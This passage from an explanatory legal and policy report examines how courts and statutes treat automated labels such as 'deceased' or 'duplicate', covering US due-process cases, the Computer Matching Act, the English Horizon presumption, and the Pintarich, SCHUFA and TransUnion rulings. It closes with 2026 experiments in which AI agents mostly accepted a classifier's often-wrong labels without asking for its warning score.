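When a federal agency writes the presumption, courts may ask for more than a rational connection. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Transportation* (1997), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required the proved fact to make the presumed fact so probable that assuming it until someone disproves it is sensible and saves time. Two years later, in *National Mining Association v. Babbitt*, the same court rejected a presumption about damage to houses near underground mines. The Interior Department had drawn a line at an angle from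 the edge of a mine up to the surface and presumed that the mine had caused any damage from earth movement within that line. The angle showed how far a mine's effects could reach, but not that the mine was the likely cause of a particular crack.

Labels often fail in the same way, because a system built to find possible cases gets used to establish actual ones. No court has applied these tests to the following figures from earlier sections, but they give a sense of how strong the links are:

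| Proved fact | Presumed fact | How often the presumed fact was true |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reported a death to Social Security in the ordinary way | The person is dead | about 99.6% |
| SAVE did not confirm a Texas voter's citizenship | The voter is not a citizen | at most 79% |
| Two registrations on Iowa's Crosscheck list share a name and birth date | One person is registered twice | 74% |
| The same, and someone voted under both | One person voted twice | 0.5% |
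| Michigan's software found fraud without an investigator | The claimant committed fraud | 15%, after the state's review |

A death report easily meets either test, but a Crosscheck match would fail both as proof of double voting. The Texas figure is harder to judge because courts rarely specify what probability counts as "so probable". They also tend to defer to an agency's knowledge of its own field, so an agency that has never measured its error rate may still win.

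### When nobody may disprove the label

In *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), the Supreme Court considered a conclusive presumption about where students lived. Connecticut charged non-residents higher university fees, and it treated a married student whose legal address was outside the state when she applied as a non-resident for as long as she studied. Margaret Kline applied from California, then married a Connecticut man, moved to the state, registered to vote and got a Connecticut driving licence. The Court ruled that the state could not deny her the lower fees based on a presumption that was not "necessarily or universally true in fact" when the state had reasonable ways to find out where she lived.

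Read broadly, that reasoning would threaten any fixed rule, since nearly every rule gives the wrong result for someone. The Court limited it in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975). A widow usually could not receive Social Security survivor's benefits unless the marriage had lasted nine months, a rule meant to stop people from marrying the dying to collect benefits. Concetta Salfi's husband had seemed healthy at the wedding and died of a heart attack about six months later. The Court upheld the rule even though it would exclude some genuine marriages, because Congress could reasonably decide that investigating each couple's motives would be too expensive and too often inconclusive.

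The Court distinguished the cases because Connecticut claimed to care about residence but refused to consider evidence of it, whereas Congress had made the length of the marriage itself the condition. Salfi could dispute how long she had been married. On that reasoning, a legislature may adopt a crude condition as long as it states it openly. It would be on much weaker ground if it limited pensions to living people and then refused to consider evidence that a pensioner was alive.

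### Who has to persuade

Agencies can't always shift the burden of persuasion on their own. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, puts the burden of proof in formal hearings on whoever proposes an order, unless another statute provides otherwise. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "burden of proof" here means the burden of persuasion. The decision ended the Labor Department's practice of awarding benefits to sick miners and injured dock workers when the evidence was evenly balanced.

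Although the ruling hurt the miners, its principle could protect a pensioner. An agency that asks for an order ending her pension is arguably the party proposing it, so the agency couldn't write a regulation that made her lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. But Congress can assign the burden of proof differently, many benefit decisions never reach a formal hearing of this kind, and the act doesn't bind states such as Michigan and Texas.

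The Constitution adds little on this point outside criminal cases. In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a New York rule that presumed anyone who applied for welfare within 75 days of quitting a job had quit to get it, unless the applicant supplied evidence to the contrary. The Court observed that the burden of persuasion in civil matters is not normally a constitutional question. Applicants already had to show that they were eligible, so the rule only specified one of the things they had to show. A rule that ends benefits someone already receives is harder to defend on that ground.

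### Notice, hearing and one "deceased" entry

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution required New York to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The state had to tell them its reasons, let them speak in person and question adverse witnesses, and have an impartial person decide. The Court reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting to prove their eligibility.

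*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out a test that weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce a wrong decision and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. The Court decided that George Eldridge didn't need a full hearing before the government ended his disability benefits, partly because those benefits don't depend on poverty and partly because doctors' reports usually settle whether someone is disabled. But the agency had already told him what it proposed to do and why, and had let him reply in writing before it stopped paying.

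Suppose the pension agency has 1,000 entries like Maria Keller's, each with a 0.93 probability that the pensioner has died. It stops payment at once, and a living pensioner needs two months to get her $1,800 a month back. As a safeguard, the agency could telephone, write, and keep paying for one more month. All the amounts are invented.

- A living pensioner goes without $3,600 for two months, and she may lose health cover and the use of her bank account, because other organisations act on the same entry.
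- About 70 of the 1,000 people are alive. Suppose the calls and letters find 60 of them.
- Staff time costs $30 a case, or $30,000. The extra month's pension for 930 dead people comes to about $1.67 million, and if the agency recovers 90% of it from their banks, it loses about $167,000.

The agency therefore pays about $3,300 for each living person it finds, which is easy to justify. If the entries came from ordinary death reports, of which only four in 1,000 are wrong, the same safeguard would cost about $61,000 for each living person found, and a court might well refuse to require it. If telephone calls alone found as many people, without the extra month's pension, the cost would be under $9,000 per person found.

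The procedure that Keller is due depends on how the agency came to record her as dead, which the label "deceased" doesn't show. *Mathews* makes her position worse because the Court considers the risk of error in the general run of cases, not in unusual ones. An agency that mixes a few thousand doubtful matches with millions of reports from relatives can truthfully cite a tiny average error rate to defend a procedure that suits only the reports.

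A notice must also have a fair chance of arriving. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), Arkansas sent a man a certified letter before selling his house for unpaid taxes, and the post office returned the letter unclaimed. The Supreme Court held that a state that learns its letter was not delivered must take further reasonable steps if it can. Michigan's unemployment agency did nothing about the thousands of letters that came back. These constitutional rules bind only governments, so a bank that locks Keller's account owes her what its contract and consumer law require.

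### The Computer Matching Act

For some labels, Congress has gone further than the courts and forbidden agencies to act on a match alone. The Privacy Act's matching rules came from the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. One of the first well-known matches was Project Match in 1977, in which the federal health and welfare department compared the government's payroll with welfare records to find employees receiving improper payments. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a study for Congress, reports that by 1988 legislators were worried that nobody knew how many matches agencies ran and that people were losing benefits over inaccurate data.

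The act only adds conditions to matches that other laws authorise, and most of these conditions apply before any records are compared. The two agencies must sign an agreement that sets out the match's purpose and legal authority, the records and data fields involved, the expected savings and what they know about the accuracy of the records. They must also tell people who apply for benefits that the government may check their details through matching. Each agency needs a data integrity board of senior officials, including its inspector general if it has one. The board must approve the agreement, normally after an analysis shows that the match is likely to save more than it costs. An agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be extended once, by a year.

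As described earlier, after a match the agency must independently verify the information, tell the person what it found and wait for a reply before it cuts a benefit. The burden of production therefore falls first on the agency, which must produce evidence beyond the match before the person has to produce anything. The match is only a reason to check. Under the U.S. Code, the agency that supplies the data may not hand over records if it has reason to believe that the receiving agency is skipping verification or notice.

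A data integrity board can waive the verification, but not the notice. The information must be limited to people's identification and the amount of benefits the other agency paid them, and the board must have a high degree of confidence that it is accurate. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997) lists three sources that qualify: the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Railroad Retirement Board and the Office of Personnel Management, which pays federal pensions. When their data need no further work, the computer records the amounts, generates the notices and adjusts the benefits without human review. The exception is sensible because an agency is the best authority on what it paid. It wouldn't naturally cover a date of death, which is neither identification nor an amount paid.

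The gaps in the act are larger than that exception. Its matching rules cover computer comparisons made to run federal benefit programs, to recover payments and debts under them, or to compare federal personnel and payroll records. They leave out:

- matches that an agency makes entirely within its own records, unless the aim is to act against federal staff;
- many tax matches, and matches for research or security clearances;
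- matches by a law-enforcement agency that is already investigating a named person;
- matches by the Department of Health and Human Services to find fraud, waste and abuse, which Congress excluded in 2010;
- comparisons with private companies' data, according to Ortiz, and comparisons that people make by hand.

The first exclusion matters for the death file. Social Security's instructions treat comparisons with its own payment and earnings files as outside the verification rule. A death recorded in its master file and passed to its payment records seems to be in the same position, so the most common way for a false death entry to stop a pension probably isn't a matching program. Checks on voter rolls don't obviously fit the definition either, since a registration isn't a benefit payment, and this is a difficulty for the matching claim that the judge in the SAVE case left undecided.

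The act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. In April 2025, Social Security recorded a group of immigrants as dead after Homeland Security ended their temporary parole. Judging by the stated reason, most of them were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

Even people who have rights under the Privacy Act may struggle to enforce them. Someone harmed by an inaccurate record can sue, but the government pays damages only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, in which case the minimum is $1,000. When a person gets a record corrected under the act's procedure, the agency must inform everyone to whom it has logged a disclosure of that record, but organisations that got the record second-hand are not informed.

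The latest amendment listed in the U.S. Code, from October 2024, let agencies give records to the Congressional Budget Office but did not change the matching rules. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another, as part of a campaign against waste and fraud. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the duties to verify and notify remain. But more sharing means more matches, and Ortiz reports that agencies already disagreed about which of their matches the act covers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, attributed the disagreement partly to unclear guidance from the White House budget office.

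### The English presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A minister's foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it isn't.

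English judges had long presumed that mechanical instruments were in working order. In 1984 Parliament reversed this for computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that there was no reason to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it without replacing it, with effect from 2000. Green (2023) explains in *computer says guilty* that the old presumption then returned.

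The Law Commission asked how a defendant who didn't know how the machine worked could produce evidence of a fault. It answered that very little evidence might be enough to rebut the presumption when the defendant couldn't be expected to produce more. The barrister Stephen Mason, who has written about electronic evidence for many years, argues that this did not turn out as the Commission hoped. He cites research by James Christie, who compared the Commission's proposals with its sources and concluded that the Commission had misunderstood or misrepresented the experts it relied on. The Crown Prosecution Service and the Post Office were among those who wanted section 69 repealed.

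The Post Office was then introducing into its branches Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting, and the courts convicted hundreds. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls.

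The prosecutions relied on two inferences. If Horizon was working properly, the money really was missing, and if the money was missing, the subpostmaster was responsible. The legal presumption supported only the first inference, but it made the second look much stronger than it was.

Theft is rare, so the base-rate effect applies to Horizon too. In an invented example, 10,000 branches balance their books weekly, which makes 520,000 accounts a year, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time and still produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If 50 subpostmasters each steal a similar amount in the same year, more than half of the shortfalls are software errors. A court that correctly finds the system generally reliable has therefore learned little about whether the defendant stole money.

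In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. The court found that the Post Office had treated shortfalls shown by an unreliable system as certain losses and had proceeded as if the accused had to prove that no loss had occurred. The Post Office had also failed to investigate properly or to disclose what it knew about the system's faults. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

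### How much of Horizon was the presumption's fault?

Green thinks the cases might well have gone differently under section 69. That is plausible, because the Post Office would have had to give a reason to trust Horizon in every contested trial. But in *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills under section 69, since the witness needed only to be familiar with the system. The Post Office had better witnesses, including a Fujitsu engineer who testified in Horizon's favour at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, whom the court wrongly convicted of theft. Such testimony would have satisfied section 69 even if it was false.

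Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, records another difficulty raised by the lawyer Graham Smith, that hardly any reported case outside road traffic shows a party expressly relying on the presumption. Mason answers that the prosecutor did rely on it in Misra's trial, and that a lack of reported cases doesn't show that nobody used it. The presumption may have had most of its effect without being mentioned, by making a challenge seem hopeless.

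An earlier Post Office program, Capture, may settle the question better. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, who campaigns for the subpostmasters, describing it in March 2026 as a faulty program that ran from floppy disks. The first Capture conviction was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. Capture was used in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. If these convictions prove unsafe, requiring prosecutors to show that the computer was working properly wasn't enough to prevent them.

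The defendants in both sets of cases lacked information. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, and a subpostmaster saw only a screen showing a shortfall. Mason adds that defence lawyers seldom know what to ask for, experts cost money, and judges refuse requests for further records on procedural grounds or because of the claimed cost. He says the presumption is only *evidential* in law, so a defendant just has to cast doubt on the computer. In practice, it can work like a shift in the burden of persuasion, even in a criminal trial, where the prosecution is supposed to prove everything.

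### The 2025 review and the position now

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to reform the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. The old rule would still apply to evidence that a device captures, including text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and data extracted from phones. A label such as "duplicate" or "fraud" would count as generated evidence, so the reform would cover it. Mason objects that the distinction is unsound because the software that extracts messages from a phone has faults too.

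The presumption has not been reformed so far. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026 but withdrew the amendment after the government offered to keep listening. In March she proposed a milder version, which would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. It would also have abolished the common-law presumption. The Conservative front bench supported her. Lord Arbuthnot read from a letter in which the minister, Baroness Levitt, explained that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal tests, and that India has a strict statutory process. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts were still functioning. Levitt preferred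 to change the rules of court instead of the statute, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment again, according to Parallel Parliament.

The resulting draft is narrower than the peers wanted. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) says the rules are meant to encourage lawyers to comply with existing conditions. One of these, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, applies when a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. That would help if someone had typed in a wrong figure, but much less if a subpostmaster had typed in the right figures and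 the software had lost some of them. The committee's June 2026 rules, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay evidence, where the new provisions would go.

### When a presumption is worth having

The main argument for presumptions is that proving everything takes too many resources. Computer evidence appears in most fraud cases and in huge numbers of driving cases, and requiring a witness to vouch for each device would slow the courts to catch a few faults. Governments have used this argument against every proposal for change. Baroness Kidron replied, as quoted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it matters all the more that the law allows it to be questioned.

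Speed is a second argument, and a good one when delay costs money that can't be recovered, as with payments to the dead. The third is that the other party often holds the evidence. A railroad knows how its train derailed, and a pensioner can prove she is alive by appearing in person. For the same reason, it is fair to presume that someone who has moved away doesn't want to vote at the old address, provided they can rebut the presumption with one signature.

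All three arguments depend on wrongly labelled people rebutting the presumption. Suppose an agency labels 1,000 people, 900 of them correctly. If 90 of the 100 mislabelled people prove their case, the presumption has worked with little effort, and ten errors remain. If only 25 do, about the share of wrongly flagged Wisconsin voters who returned their postcards, 75 errors remain. The agency then sees 975 labels that nobody has disproved and may conclude that its system is 97.5% accurate, although only 92% of those labels are correct.

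The presumption fails most badly when the person would need records that the other side controls. Misra would have needed Fujitsu's error logs, and many Australians under Robodebt needed old payslips that their employers could have found more easily. It also fails when the person must prove something that leaves no documents, as when Bismillah Bee had to show in Telangana that she did not own a car.

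Mason proposes a way to keep most of the savings. The parties would first agree which computer evidence they don't dispute, and the court would order technical disclosure and expert evaluation only for the rest. Chakrabarti's March amendment worked on the same principle. This suits a criminal trial, where the defendant is present and usually has a lawyer, so if evidence goes unchallenged, someone chose not to challenge it. The method would suit a pension agency only under the same conditions. Keller may not challenge the "deceased" entry because the letter went to an old address, and then only a check by the agency before it stops her pension will find the mistake.

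## Court rulings on whether an automated label is a decision

The rules on notice, hearings and proof mostly help Maria Keller only after somebody has made a decision about her or harmed her. If a program marked her record and no official looked at it, an agency may argue that she has no decision to challenge. Three courts have considered versions of this problem since 2018. The Australian judges asked whether an official had reached a conclusion, the EU judges asked whether someone relied heavily on the computer's output, and the US judges asked whether an outsider had received the label.

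### Pintarich: a letter that nobody had read

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian businessman, was late with four years of tax returns. In November 2014 the tax office billed him A$1,156,788, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to Pintarich by phone. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018) records differing accounts of the call. Celantano noted that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February 2015, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to show his bank.

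Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano hadn't read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich's bank lent him the money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The office then told him that he still owed the interest, and in May 2015 gave him 14 days to pay A$344,605. A year later it cancelled only a small part of that.

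Pintarich argued that the office had already cancelled the interest in its letter and could not go back on that. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, cancelled the interest, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled for the tax office. In their view, cancelling the interest required a decision, which involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay the tax but not about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he couldn't cancel more than A$75,000.

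The majority took this definition from a refugee case about whether a tribunal member who had signed a ruling could still consider a late submission. Nobody in that case disputed that the member had reached a conclusion. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the definition a poor guide to a dispute about software, since government departments already use automated systems for bulk decisions and involve people only when someone asks for a review. Kerr would have asked whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand it as a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without reading it.

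Kerr's test would not force agencies to stand by every software error, because Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a legally flawed decision as void and make it again. The tax office had chosen not to argue this. Kerr's approach would require an agency to identify a legal flaw, whereas the majority's allows it to rely on an officer's account of what he was thinking.

The ruling leaves most of the loss with the person who relied on the letter. Pintarich's accountant had told the office that his client could not borrow any more. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, and pointed out that the bank may have made a loan it would otherwise have refused.

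Pintarich might have done better arguing that the letter and his payment formed a contract, or that the office had to keep a promise he had relied on. The judges declined to consider these arguments because he had not raised them at trial, where the office could have answered with evidence. Someone in his position should therefore raise them from the start.

The mistake in Pintarich's letter was in his favour. When a computer instead gives someone an adverse label, the majority's reasoning could help them argue that the agency has no decision to enforce, but it could also leave them with nothing to appeal against. The majority accepted that their definition may not suit every legal question. Some statutes, such as Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, avoid the problem by letting a computer program's decision count as the agency's own.

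### SCHUFA: when a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores people's creditworthiness. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate the chance that someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it refused to say which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing the score was itself a decision.

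Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and is based solely on automated processing. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

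The judges wanted to close a gap that would let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever made it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, but SCHUFA would not have to tell her. If a bank employee signed each refusal, the bank might also argue that its own step wasn't solely automated.

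SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court had to determine whether German law contains a valid exception. That court had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

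Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions*, a law firm's commentary, notes a weak point in the EU court's ruling, which is that a scoring company may fall outside the rule if its customer relies heavily on other factors. The firm hopes for guidance on what the ruling means by "draws strongly". The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, and the scoring company may not know which.

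A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low credit scores may be following the scores, or its own checks of income and debt may lead it to refuse the same people. Comparing its decisions on applicants with similar finances but different scores would therefore be a better test of its reliance on the scores than counting refusals.

### What the explanation has to contain

The follow-up case came from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. A court found in 2019 that the company had not properly explained the assessment, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

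According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, is incompatible with the GDPR.

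The agency could easily explain Maria Keller's match in this way, by telling her that her name and birth year agreed with an entry on a list of deaths but the postcodes differed. On the invented figures used earlier, a different birth year would have cut the probability of a match from 0.93 to less than 0.01. She could then see that the match rested on a common name and a single year, and dispute it by giving her full date of birth.

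An explanation doesn't establish that the underlying data are right, but the GDPR separately gives people the right to see their data and have errors corrected.

### New rules in the UK and a proposal in the EU

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22, which banned software from making significant decisions about people unless an exception applied. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally let software make such decisions. The ban, with narrow exceptions, remains for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

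An organisation that uses the new freedom must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules should still apply when a clerk approves every case without looking. The act doesn't settle whether an organisation that only supplies a score or label has made a decision. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind UK courts, because it came after the UK left the EU.

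In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft turns the article into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also lets a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would make automated loan refusals easier to justify. The draft would not reverse SCHUFA, because a scoring company whose customers rely strongly on its scores would still need to meet one of the conditions. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

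### TransUnion: a label that stayed in the file

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting companies, began selling businesses an extra check on their customers. It compared each customer's name with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom it is generally illegal to do business. In 2011 it still compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list.

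Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in February 2011. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the dealership received a credit report with an alert that his name matched a name on the Treasury Department's sanctions list. A salesman told him that the dealership would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion called such results "potential" matches, but the salesman's statement did not include that qualification.

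Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit reporting companies to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and lets consumers claim damages for wilful violations. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, by five votes to four, that 6,332 of the group could not sue at all. Only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors during the seven months the case covered could sue over the accuracy of their files.

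Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that federal courts may hear only real disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has created a right to sue. The harm need not be physical or financial, but it must closely resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Kavanaugh compared a false alert to defamation, which requires that a damaging statement reach someone else. He likened an alert that stayed in TransUnion's database to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

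TransUnion argued that the label "potential match" was literally true. The Court replied that the harm of being labelled a potential terrorist is close enough to the harm of being labelled a terrorist. The same reasoning could help citizens whom Texas listed as "potential noncitizens".

The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might send out their files at any time. The majority answered that a serious and imminent risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm, but not damages. Its example was a woman who gets home safely even though a reckless driver was swerving across the road behind her.

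But the risk here was not small, since TransUnion had sent out 23% of the group's reports in seven months. At that rate, it would have sent out more than half within two years, though this is a rough estimate because some people apply for credit far more often than others.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. According to *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, he argued that people suing over a duty Congress created to the public at large must show a concrete injury. But when Congress gives a right to particular people, the violation of that right is enough for them to sue. On this view, all 8,185 people could sue because TransUnion owed each of them a careful procedure for their own file.

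Justice Elena Kagan also wrote a dissent. She accepted that plaintiffs always need a concrete injury, but she expected her approach to give the same result as Thomas's in all but highly unusual cases, according to Howe (2021) in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*. She objected that the Court had never before told a specific group that the Constitution forbids a suit Congress had allowed it to bring, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reported.

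The law review article *Standing and Privacy Harms* criticises the Court for nearly eliminating private lawsuits as a way to enforce many privacy laws. State courts don't have the same restriction, so some people can still sue there, although federal rules tend to influence state judges, according to the article. The ruling also gives people little help before anyone else has used a label, when it is easiest to correct.

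### One "duplicate" label under the three tests

Suppose a city housing office's program confuses two women called Maria Keller, both born in 1948, and marks one woman's record as a duplicate of the other's. The office sends the label to the pension agency, which pays only one pension per person. The three courts answered different legal questions, so the table applies their reasoning by analogy.

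| What happens | Pintarich: has an official decided? | SCHUFA: is the housing office's label a decision? | TransUnion: has Keller suffered a harm she can sue over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The housing office stores the label | No | No | No |
| The pension agency receives the label and only files it | No | No | Probably not |
| The agency's program stops her pension | No, unless a statute treats the program's output as a decision | Yes | Yes |
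| A clerk stops her pension because of the label, without checking | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk investigates, wrongly agrees with the label and stops her pension | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Sending the label to the pension agency is probably not a concrete harm under TransUnion, because "duplicate" doesn't damage anyone's reputation. The answer might be different if the label were "fraud". The U.S. Supreme Court also declined to count the handling of files inside TransUnion as publication, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had read the files rather than just processed them. That could be an obstacle when one agency's computer sends a label to another's and no person sees it. Once Keller loses her pension, she can sue in federal court, because losing money is the most obvious kind of concrete harm, but she would still need to identify a law that the agencies had broken.

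The tests differ most when the pension agency's program acts alone. Under Pintarich, Keller could argue that the agency must keep paying because nobody decided to stop. The agency could reply that there is no decision to appeal. Under SCHUFA, she could require the housing office to explain how it matched the records, something the pension agency probably doesn't know. If a statute allows the agencies to automate such decisions, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

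The SCHUFA test also works best for careless approval. A clerk who stops the pension without checking the label has probably made a decision in the Australian sense, even though the clerk added nothing to it. Under SCHUFA, the housing office would still be responsible for the label because the clerk relied on it. But the housing office can't see whether the clerk checked, so it may owe Keller an explanation without knowing it.

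## Experiments on what AI agents do with another system's output

The housing office in the last example can't see whether the pension agency's clerk checked its "duplicate" label. If an AI agent did the clerk's job, the agency could log every step, including whether the agent looked anything up before acting. In 2026, several research teams gave agents another system's output, which was often wrong, and recorded what the agents did with it.

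### An agent that could ask for a warning

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, had language model agents sort research papers into 40 subjects. The agent read a paper's title and abstract and could query a classifier, a separately trained program that also used the citations between papers. One type of query returned the classifier's label and confidence, and another returned a warning score. The instructions told the agent that a higher score meant the classifier was more likely to be wrong. The agent could make up to six queries per paper.

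The classifier was wrong about slightly more than half of the sampled papers, but the agent's answers matched its labels for 97.6 to 99.2% of papers, depending on the group. In 83% of cases the agent made one query, for the label, and did not request the warning score. By rejecting only about 2% of the labels, the agent in effect let the labels decide. Reviewers who rejected that few labels in the earlier example of a half-wrong list would have done the same.

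Following the classifier was still better than going without it. Wang and Vemuri grouped the papers by how many of their neighbours in the citation network belonged to the same subject, and the share of correct answers in each group was:

| Neighbours in the same subject | Agent with no tools | Classifier alone | Agent with the classifier | Agent that could see neighbours' subjects | Best of the three agents' answers |
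|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 41% |
| 30 to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 81% | 93% |

The last column shows the accuracy of someone who always knew which agent to believe. It is 12 to 22 points above that of the agent with the classifier, and Wang and Vemuri treat the difference as accuracy lost by deferring. That overstates the loss, because nobody has such hindsight. The researchers also gave the tool for looking up neighbours' subjects to a separate agent, so the agent with the classifier could only have read the warning score or relied on the abstract.

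The models came from Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest could barely use the classifier. The agent agreed with the classifier 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. This increase was mostly an improvement, since the 1.5-billion model was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the classifier. But between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the agent's gap to the best available answer grew from 12 to 22 points for papers with similar neighbours. The larger model was better at using neighbours' subjects, but an agent that followed the classifier did not benefit from that.

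Wang and Vemuri then tried a filter that replaced the classifier's answer with the neighbour-based one when enough neighbours shared a label. It raised accuracy from 71% to 83% for papers with similar neighbours but lowered it from 29% to 18% for papers with dissimilar ones, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. A trained filter that used four clues, including the classifier's confidence, reached 49.6%. Wang and Vemuri estimated that the best possible filter based on those clues would reach 51 to 54%, so the clues could not reveal most of the classifier's errors. The four clues didn't include the warning score, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would have gained by asking for it.

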